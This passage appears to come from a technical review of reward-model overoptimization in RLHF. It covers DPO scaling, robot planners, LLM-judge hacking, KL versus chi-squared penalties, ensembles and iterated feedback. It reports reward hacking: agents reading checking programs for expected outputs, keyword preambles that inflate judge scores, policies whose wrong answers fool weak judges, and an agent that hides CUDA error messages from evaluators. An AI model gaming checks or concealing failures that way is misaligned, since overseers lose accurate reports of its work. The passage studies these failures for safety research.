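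For this second source, Gao and colleagues pointed to recursive reward modeling, describing RLHF as a first step toward it. The scheme is meant to improve the labels. It does not remove the first source, because every agent in the chain, including each assistant, still trains against a learned reward model, and training can still push the agent past the peak. They also noted that recursive reward modeling has theoretical limitations, citing a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when the evaluator's observations may be misleading.

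## Later tests of the overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of gold reward on one set of prompts, with GPT-3 models and two ways of optimizing against a reward model. Researchers have since looked for the same curve in training methods that have no separate reward model, in larger collections of comparisons and in robots. Quality fell under heavy optimization in most of these settings, but in some it fell without rising first.

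### Training on preferences without a reward model

In RLHF, developers often subtract a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the proxy reward. For any reward function r, the policy that best trades reward against this penalty has a known formula:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

Here π₀ is the starting policy and y is an answer. Rearranging gives r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, so every policy implies a reward function. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) inserts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry rule, where the constant cancels, and trains the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded comparisons under that rule. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, change only the loss function, the quantity that training reduces.

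It was not obvious that these methods would overoptimize, because Gao and colleagues had attributed the fall in gold reward mainly to policies drifting toward answers unlike the reward model's training data, and a DPO policy generates no new answers during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested all three methods on Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of λ for each method and size so that the policies ended at different KL divergences. In place of the gold reward, they used the win rate, which is the share of a policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts that GPT-4 preferred to the summaries in the dataset.

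Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, for all three methods. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. Policies with loose penalties did best after only a quarter of the training data and then declined. IPO declined less than the other two methods, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. The benefit of size fits the 2022 finding that larger reward models withstood more optimization, because in these methods the policy is also its own reward model.

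The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), fitted the win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence, did about as well, and it has the same form as the 2022 formula for best-of-n. The experiment therefore supports d as the right scale and confirms that the curve rises and then falls, but it does not show which formula is more accurate. Neither formula can hold for very large d, since both fall without limit and a win rate cannot go below zero.

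Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether a policy's accuracy on the comparisons predicts its win rate. It barely did for DPO and SLiC, and the weak relationship for IPO arose entirely because larger models were better at both. This counts against Gao and colleagues' hope that developers could judge a reward model's robustness from its held-out error, at least when the same network is both reward model and policy.

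The researchers explain the decline by noting that comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the data hold two contradictory labels comparing the first two. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of these two answers' probabilities, and it is lowest when they are equally likely relative to the starting policy. A policy that gives each of them 50% reaches the minimum, but so does one that gives each almost nothing and puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which nobody judged. In a small artificial environment with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

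### How the peak grows with the number of comparisons

The 2022 experiment did not produce a formula for the effect of more comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their formula, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence the policy may reach.

Their experiment repeats the 2022 design with newer and larger models. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, a 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 answers, which the researchers paired into 300 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding all of a prompt's comparisons at once. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest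 average gold reward reached with each proxy.

For the 0.6B proxy, the curve a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The pattern held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential weighting, which gives each answer the weight exp(r/λ) from the formula above. It also held when they drew labels at random by the Bradley-Terry rule, which changed about a third of the labels.

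The experiment is strong evidence that returns to more labels diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root as the exact curve. A plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the 0.6B proxy, practically tying the square root, and fit very slightly better when labels were noisy. The square root fit better by a statistically significant margin only for the two larger proxies.

The theory behind the formula uses a simplified world. There are many possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes any given answer relevant with probability p, so p stands for how much a comparison collected for one prompt helps with another. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more over the starting policy than

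σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms in the minimum come from separate arguments. The KL term starts from the fact that the starting policy chooses answers without knowing their rewards, so its average gain is zero. If a policy differs from it by K nats, a standard inequality limits the new policy's average gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A normal distribution that shifts upward without changing shape gains exactly this much, as in the earlier calculation, so a policy optimizing the gold reward itself could reach the limit.

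The M comparisons in the data involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward answer among the 2pM, and the highest of n normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n) on average.

The researchers also give a method that comes close to this limit. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses all M comparisons and ranks the answers completely. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant answer that its KL budget allows. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the result is within a factor of √2 of the limit when M and K are large.

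If p = 1 and the KL budget does not bind, the limit with 300,000 comparisons is σ√(2 log 600,001), or about 5.16σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to about 5.59σ, or roughly 8%. Benefiting from the extra labels also takes more optimization. The KL budget has to exceed 13.3 nats in the first case and 15.6 in the second, which for best-of-n means about 1.6 million and 16 million draws per answer. If a comparison helps with only one prompt in a thousand (p = 0.001), the limits are lower and the same tenfold increase in labels raises them by about 17%.

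The proof covers the height of the peak but not the decline after it. The best proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected gold reward given all the labels. Optimizing this proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward, and KL budget beyond the peak brings no further gain. The declines in the experiments must come from reward models that depart from this ideal, for instance by making confident predictions for answers the labels give no information about.

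The fits also don't test the constants in the formula, since a and b are free. Taken literally with p = 1, the limit in this experiment would stop depending on M at about 1,500 comparisons, because 8,192 draws use only 8 nats, yet the measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. This doesn't contradict the formula, because a limit may lie well above what real reward models achieve, but it means the formula and the measurements agree only on the shape of the curve. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy, since both of their methods select or reweight answers from a fixed model. They name policy training and human preferences as the next tests.

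### A robot that plans against a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied overoptimization in robots rather than language models. Their planner searches for good actions at every step instead of learning a new policy. At each step, it takes a 20-step plan from a policy that imitates demonstrations, draws 256 noisy variations of that plan, scores each one with a learned reward model, and averages them with weights proportional to exp(score/λ). It then executes the first action of the averaged plan and replans. A lower λ puts more weight on the best-scoring plans, so λ sets how hard the planner optimizes.

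The researchers trained the reward models on comparisons between pairs of clips, using the Bradley-Terry rule as Christiano and colleagues did. For two simulated walking robots, crowd workers made 2,000 comparisons. For a simulated arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate, the researchers used synthetic labels and also judged clips themselves, without knowing the true returns. The planner had access to the exact simulator, so any loss relative to planning with the true reward came from the reward model.

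| Task and labels | Imitating policy alone | Gentle search (λ = 3) | Hard search (λ = 0.01) | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

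The numbers are average true returns, and harder search lowered them in every row. The hopper result is partly due to the planner, since the robot also fell over when the planner searched hard with the true reward. The planner looks only 20 steps ahead and misses falls that come later.

The most surprising result came from the human labels for the drawer. One researcher's choices agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs he decided, and the reward model trained on the human labels had the highest held-out accuracy in the study, 97%. Yet under hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The cause appears to be the 55 of 300 pairs that the labeler marked as too close to call. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 random pairs from that set made no difference, but dropping the 55 close ones brought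 the success rate back to zero. The planner mostly chooses among similar plans, so its success depends on the order of pairs that a person finds hard to tell apart, which even a highly accurate evaluator can leave out.

Within each task, a curve of the form a·d − b·d², the same form as the 2022 curve for best-of-n, explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the change in true return. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. In the two walking-robot tasks, true return rose at first and peaked at about d = 1.2 and d = 1.0, or KL divergences of roughly 1.4 nats and 1 nat. In the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, true return fell from the start, so a was negative. In a window-opening task, harder search raised true return throughout.

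Bakshi and Bose also derive what sets the initial slope when the planner draws a plan from its weights. Let ρ be the correlation between learned and true returns over the plans the planner considers, and write η for 1/λ. For small η, weighting plans by exp(η · score) raises the average true return by η times the covariance of the two returns. The KL divergence is η² times half the variance of the learned return. Eliminating η gives

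gain ≈ √2 · ρ · (standard deviation of the true return) · d

This agrees with the earlier example, in which the gold reward and an independent error both have variance 1. There ρ is 1/√2, so the slope is 1, matching the value of α. The same derivation shows that the average true return rises exactly as long as the two returns are positively correlated under the current weights. The average peaks when the reward model no longer ranks the planner's favored plans correctly.

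Ordinary accuracy checks do not measure ρ. The drawer reward model with 500 synthetic labels reached 88% accuracy on held-out comparisons, but its ρ on the planner's own proposals was 0.07. The hopper reward model's per-step correlation with the true reward was only 0.08 on the labeled data, but its ρ was 0.66. Hard search usually made the reward model rank plans worse by taking the robot to unfamiliar positions, away from the imitating policy's usual path.

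The study is small, and all its tasks are simulated. Most results average 10 runs, and the only human judgements on the arm tasks come from the two researchers. It is still useful evidence on the 2022 laws, because the quadratic shape held with a very different kind of optimizer and the initial gain appeared on only some tasks.

### Rewards from language-model judges

Developers increasingly use a language model to supply the reward without training it on comparisons for the task. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policy models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve grade-school math problems. A judge model received each solution but not the correct answer, and its confidence that the solution was right became the reward. Wang ran 12 combinations of policy and judge.

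Accuracy on held-out problems, measured with the policy always giving its most likely answer, never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any combination, while the judges' acceptance rate rose in every combination where Wang recorded it. Under a 3B judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate climbed from 57% to 91% as its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Under a weak 1B judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. A typical accepted answer had correct reasoning for a word problem but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Accuracy fell less under judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, and it stayed flat under the strongest judge.

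In a control run that used correctness itself as the reward, the larger policy's accuracy rose by about 5 points, so it had room to improve. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even then, and its flat accuracy may partly reflect the short training. Wang also found that the accuracy of randomly sampled training answers did rise and then fall in most combinations, much like a 2022 curve. In the four cases he checked, the rise came mostly from the policy giving its most common answers more often, and those answers did not detectably improve. Some of the early gain in other reinforcement learning experiments may have the same source.

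A single measure of quality can also hide overoptimization. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies trained on visual reward models whose task success rises while one kind of failure becomes more common, so a curve of average success would show no overoptimization. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, report that accuracy in legal reasoning collapsed from 50% to 7%. This result has little bearing on learned reward models, because they optimized a hand-written formula that rewarded length, and the policy's answers may simply have hit the limit on output length.

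### When the policy acts on the measure

An adversarial Goodhart effect occurs when the policy manipulates the measure itself, for example by obtaining the answers that a scoring program expects. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down, perhaps abruptly, once systems could do this.

An abrupt change is plausible. By the earlier formula, raising a behavior's probability from q to 1 takes −log q nats. If a policy manipulates its score in one run in a million, making it always do so takes 13.8 nats. If a more capable policy does so in one run in a hundred, it takes only 4.6 nats, which is well within the range of ordinary training. Curves measured on weaker policies would not predict this change.

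By 2026, researchers were recording such behavior in AI agents. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) matches the 11 categories of exploit in a benchmark of agent runs to types of Goodhart effect. It classifies reading the checking program's source code to extract the expected outputs as adversarial. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions to score better. In one case the optimizer found that the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and added a fixed preamble full of them to every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, though the preamble added nothing of substance.

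An agent that reads the checking program has stepped outside the task, whereas the keyword preamble stayed within the rules and exploited an error in the judge, much as the policies of 2022 exploited errors in their reward models. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* covers both by defining the adversarial type as an optimizer actively exploiting the gap between proxy and goal. Much ordinary overoptimization would count as adversarial under that definition, and the warning about broken laws applies most clearly to agents that step outside the task. The recorded runs show that agents can now do this when they have access to the checking program. They do not show how gold reward changes with KL divergence when a policy does this during training.

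*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that improving the evaluation might stop helping once an agent is capable enough. Checking more aspects of an agent's work improves the outcome as long as the agent leaves the evaluation system alone. But a sufficiently capable agent could spend effort on producing output that is harder to assess, and so reduce the evaluation's coverage faster than developers extend it. The paper gives a partial analysis of this conjecture but no proof.

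## Whether regularization, ensembles and fresh feedback prevent overoptimization

Most RLHF training already guards against overoptimization with a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. A reward model should be most reliable on answers like those in its training data, so a policy that stays near its starting point should encounter few serious reward errors. In the 2022 experiment, the penalty had no more effect than stopping training early. Later theoretical work explains when a KL penalty can fail, and some researchers have proposed replacing it with a stricter penalty. Other remedies try to improve the reward itself by combining several reward models or collecting new labels during training.

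### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They proved that when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base policy stays close to zero. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, it eventually falls at least as fast as one of these exponentials.

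The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and a target gain c. The new policy gives answers with a proxy reward above t a fraction c/t of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting policy. These answers add about c or more to the average proxy reward. If the starting policy exceeded t with probability q, the KL divergence is at most

(c/t) · log(c/(tq))

With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so raising t pushes the KL divergence toward zero while the gain stays at c or above.

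Suppose q = 1/t³ and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives extreme answers 1% of the time instead of once in a billion, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most 0.16 nats. With t = 1 million, it gives them once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence is at most 0.0003 nats. The true reward hardly changes. If it follows a normal distribution under the starting policy, the inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' limit allows a gain of less than 0.03 standard deviations at 0.0003 nats.

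When errors are light-tailed, by contrast, weakening the KL penalty can make the true reward grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove this for cases where the true reward is also light-tailed, has no upper limit, and is independent of the error.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores looked approximately normal for 16,000 sequences written by a chat model but were ambiguous for random tokens. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched adversarially for token sequences with very high scores. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in proxy reward. These two models therefore do not seem to allow the catastrophe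 that the proof describes, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

Light-tailed errors alone are not enough to prevent overoptimization, because real errors are probably not independent of quality. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is standard normal. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. This proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and neither the true reward nor the error is heavy-tailed. Yet answers in that middle range reach a proxy reward of 6 roughly a million times as often as better answers do. The average true reward among the highest-scoring answers therefore never gets above 1, however strict the selection, whereas with independent errors it would keep growing. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues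 saw overoptimization even though reward models appear light-tailed. They also allow that OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

The proof shows that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it is most likely to do so when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to keep it at a target. A policy can then make its exploits more extreme, and sacrifice quality to do so, without increasing the KL divergence. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the catastrophe but distorts the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as with a trading agent's profits.

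### Chi-squared penalties

Optimization can also favor a rare answer without an infinite tail. Suppose the starting policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time and a good answer 10% of the time. Once in a million times, it gives a nonsense answer. The true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, respectively. The reward model scores the first two answers correctly but gives the nonsense answer 20.

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales. The nonsense answer takes over once λ falls below about 1.45, because 20/λ then exceeds log(1,000,000), or 13.8. The chi-squared penalty uses the chi-squared divergence instead, which is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the starting policy's answers. With a penalty of λ/2 times this divergence, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by (r − c)/λ, or by zero where that is negative, with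 c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| Penalty | λ | Ordinary answer | Good answer | Nonsense answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.10 |
| KL | 3 | 86.5% | 13.4% | 0.08% | 0.13 |
| KL | 2 | 82.8% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0.13 |
| KL | 1 | 0.2% | 0.06% | 99.8% | −1.00 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 81% | 19% | 0.002% | 0.19 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 0% | 99.98% | 0.02% | 1.00 |

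The λ values for the two penalties are on different scales, so it is more useful to compare the best result each penalty can reach. No KL penalty gets the average true reward above 0.14, while a chi-squared penalty gets it close to 1. Under a chi-squared penalty, the nonsense answer would still win only if λ were below about 0.00004.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that if rewards span a range R, a KL penalty lets an answer become up to about exp(R/λ) times as likely, while adding a chi-squared term limits the factor to about 1 + R/λ. For R = 20 and λ = 1, these factors are 485 million and 21. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, so with 64 draws the nonsense answer would appear at most 64 times in a million.

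Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee from the chi-squared divergence. Let r now stand for the correlation between proxy and true reward over the starting policy's behavior, and let χ² be the divergence of the new policy from the starting one. If each reward is measured in its own standard deviations under the starting policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

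In these units, the proxy reward equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error with variance 1. Moving from policy π₀ to π changes the average error by the average, under π₀, of (π/π₀ − 1) times the error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this change cannot exceed √χ². Subtracting the largest possible error contribution, √(1 − r²)·√χ², from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the bound.

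In the nonsense example, the proxy has a correlation of 0.998 with the true reward on the starting policy's answers, which would reassure a developer who checked it. The KL-penalized policy with λ = 1 gains 66 standard deviations of proxy reward, but the term subtracted in the bound is almost 70. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to about 3.7 standard deviations of true reward, and the actual loss is 3.7. For the chi-squared policy with λ = 0.1, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 2.8, and the actual gain is 3.0.

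Laidlaw and colleagues subtract λ√χ² from the proxy reward, where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a weaker correlation r between the proxy and the true reward requires a stronger penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from this rule. The rule does not guarantee an improvement, but if the bound is positive, the true reward must have risen.

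For agents that act over many steps, they apply the penalty to the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual RLHF penalty compares only the actions chosen in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy under the usual penalty, but it moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are the same.

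| True reward (higher is better) | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

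The results are medians over five training runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Choosing that strength requires the true reward, which a developer does not have. Most of the improvement in glucose control came from using the occupancy measure, where the chi-squared penalty on actions alone did no better than the starting policy. In the RLHF test, the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation among the KL runs.

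Huang and colleagues modify DPO, which trains a policy without a separate reward model. They replace the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀ with the ratio plus its logarithm, where π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the starting policy. They prove that, given enough comparisons, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the starting policy's answers cover well. DPO's guarantee depends instead on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy it could have learned. Their proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry rule applied to the true reward.

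Outside these settings, the advantage of chi-squared penalties is less clear. Bakshi and Bose replaced their planner's exponential weights with chi-squared ones. Under hard search, the average true return rose from 262 to 364 on HalfCheetah, but fell from 504 to 480 on the drawer task and barely changed on the plate task. The two rules gave similar returns at an equal distance from the starting weights, so chi-squared weights helped mainly by staying closer to them. One likely reason for the limited benefit is that the planner chooses among only 256 plans, so neither rule can make a plan more than 256 times as likely. This leaves little room for the extremely rare exploits that chi-squared penalties suppress.

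### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble is a group of separately trained reward models whose scores are combined. If one model overrates a strange answer by accident, the others may not. In the nonsense example, suppose one of five models gives the nonsense answer a score of 20 and the others give it 0. The average score is 4 and the lowest is 0. With either as the reward, the nonsense answer stays extremely rare even under a KL penalty with λ = 1.

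Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied ensembles of reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold model in place of people. Averaging the models' scores brought only limited gains, according to Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Conservative optimization was more promising. It maximizes a cautious summary of the scores, such as the lowest one or the average minus a measure of how much the models disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking."

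Ensembles are limited by the errors their members share. The members usually learn from the same comparisons, so their data has the same gaps, and networks of the same design tend to fill those gaps in similar ways. If longer answers always won in the comparisons, every member can learn to reward length. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, each with a variance of 1. Averaging five models reduces the total variance from 2 to 1.2, but adding more models can never reduce it below 1. The models' disagreement reflects only the independent parts, so penalizing disagreement does not correct the shared part.

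Bakshi and Bose found that, on their planner's own proposals, the disagreement among five reward models understated the true spread of the errors by a factor of up to 2.8, which implies that in the worst case most of the error was shared. A cautious ensemble, using the average minus one standard deviation, still restored performance on the drawer task under hard search. Its return was 801 and it succeeded in all 10 runs, while a single model had a return of 504 and succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. The ensemble did not help on the plate task, where the return was 406 compared with 436. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the drawer planner had reached unfamiliar positions where the models disagreed, whereas the plate planner was pursuing errors on which they agreed.

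Wolf and colleagues combined reward models trained on data from successive rounds of labeling. Neither averaging the models' scores nor averaging their parameters clearly beat using the newest model alone. When the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, both the average and the lowest score improved substantially.

### Fresh feedback

Collecting new labels on the policy's current behavior should correct errors wherever training has taken the policy. Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning, in which the gold reward after moving a distance d is d(α − β log d). For simplicity, they assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. The second assumption is plausible because without a KL penalty d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

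If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold reward. Multiplying by k and separating the logarithm gives the total:

R = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The k rounds therefore add βd log k to the gold reward. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36. Four rounds over the same distance add 1.88, for a total of 3.24. Under the formula, the peak is also k times as high and k times as far away, so four rounds could reach a gain of 5.4 at d = 10.9.

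The gain cannot keep growing with the number of rounds k. As k increases, each round stays closer to its starting policy, where the formula is unreliable. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the result to hold only up to some number of rounds, which they left for later experiments to determine.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of feedback with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labeled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

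The most reliable method trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original starting point each time. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank with each round, but the gains leveled off after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained after four. With a single round, gold reward collapsed below its starting level beyond about 200 nats, whereas it stayed above that level with repeated feedback and a restarted policy.

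Pooling the data increases both the number of labels and their freshness, but another configuration separates the two effects. Reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 instructions also prevented the collapse, though they had no more data than the first round's model. Pooling worked even better, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

The formula describes a policy that continues training from where the last round ended. In the experiment, with comparisons sampled from every round, such a policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result gave steadier progress but did not rescue the runs that had overoptimized most. These results contradict the assumption that α and β stay constant, at least once a round has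 overoptimized. They do not test the formula exactly, because each round ran for 6,000 training steps, whereas the formula divides a fixed distance into short rounds. A policy that stopped each round before its peak might still improve in later rounds, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for developers who do not restart.

The robot experiments provide a cleaner comparison because the total number of labels was fixed. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on clips from the planner's attempts at the drawer task. Under hard search, the return rose from 504 to 834, with success in 8 of 10 runs. Adding a cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, with success in all 10 runs. This was about as good as using 2,000 labels collected in advance. The labels were synthetic, generated by a noisy program that knew the true return.

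### When the labels are wrong

Random labeling mistakes slow learning but don't change what the reward model would learn from unlimited data, so more labels or fresh ones still help. But the reward model also learns systematic mistakes, such as a preference for confident but false answers, and these become part of the goal the policy is trained toward.

Ensembles do not protect against systematic mistakes, because every member learns the same mistakes from the same labels. Fresh feedback corrects only exploits that evaluators recognize as bad, so it helps little with errors that come from the evaluators' own preferences, such as the reward pits in the Atari experiments.

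Penalties on distance still limit the damage, because they restrict how far any error can move the policy, whatever caused it. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound also remains valid, provided that r is the correlation with the true reward, which is difficult to estimate. Suppose the reward model has a correlation of 0.95 with the evaluator's judgement, which itself has a correlation of 0.6 with the true reward, and the two sets of errors are independent. Then r is 0.57, and the penalty should be 2.6 times as strong as one based on 0.95. A developer who checks the reward model only against the evaluator will therefore make the penalty too weak. Huang and colleagues' guarantee would apply to the wrong goal, because it assumes that the labels come from the true reward.

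Bakshi and Bose used a separate check to set the strength of a chi-squared penalty. They ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and measured how often the reward model agreed with the ranking. If the estimated correlation was zero or negative, the planner did not search. When they ranked the pairs by true return, the robot opened the drawer in all 50 runs, even with the reward model trained on human labels, for which every other hard-search remedy had failed. With that model, the check turned search off, so the robot kept most of the imitating policy's return but did not improve on it.

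Rankings by people gave mixed results. When the researcher whose labels had trained the reward model also ranked the pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the reward model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it barely searched and succeeded in all 10. Mistakes shared by the first researcher and the reward model may not fully explain the difference, since both researchers marked about 70% of the pairs as ties, which inflates the agreement on the rest. After a correction for ties, the first researcher's rankings also led to 10 successes. Bakshi and Bose do prove, assuming normally distributed scores, that a labeler's errors make the check more cautious when they are independent of the reward model's errors, but can make it overconfident when the labeler and the reward model share errors.

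## The proof that partial observations reward looking good

Evaluators can make systematic mistakes because they did not see everything a system did. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball fooled people judging it from video clips. AI agents that use software give evaluators many more chances to miss something. An agent may run hundreds of commands, and ChatGPT users give its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages it read.

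In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what RLHF teaches an agent when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. They proved that if training produces a suboptimal policy that looks better to the evaluator than the optimal one, then the evaluator overrates that policy's behavior more than the optimal policy's, underrates it less, or both.

### The missing error message

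In the main example, an agent works in a user's terminal to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. The evaluator judges the agent by reading a log of every command's output. The agent can add a short instruction to the CUDA command to discard error messages. A successful installation then still leaves a message in the log, but a failed one leaves nothing.

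After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, install CUDA with errors shown, or install it with errors hidden. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability p. The drivers are worth 1 point, and a working CUDA installation is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, or 5 + r if the agent hid the failure, where r is how much the evaluator minds the failure being hidden.

Suppose the log confirms the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped there, for a total of 1 point, or it tried, failed and hid the error, for a total of −4 − r. Let h be the probability that the evaluator gives to the hidden failure. They then expect a total of 1 − h(5 + r) from this quiet log. A log with a visible CUDA error is worth 1 − 5 = −4. The quiet log therefore looks better whenever 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

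h < 5/(5 + r)

A successful installation looks the same and earns the same either way, so this condition alone decides between hiding errors and showing them.

With r = 1, hiding the error looks better unless the evaluator is at least 83% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure. An evaluator who thinks it 50% likely expects −2 points from the quiet log and −4 from the visible error. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, they prefer the quiet log 88% of the time because of this two-point lead. The threshold falls to 50% at r = 5 and 20% at r = 20, so evaluators who mind hidden failures more will favor the visible error at lower levels of suspicion.

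The table uses p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 0.5. The observed return is the total the evaluator expects after reading the log, averaged over success and failure.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return | Observed return | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Installs CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Installs CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

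The best policy installs CUDA with errors shown, but training on the evaluator's feedback picks the one that hides them.

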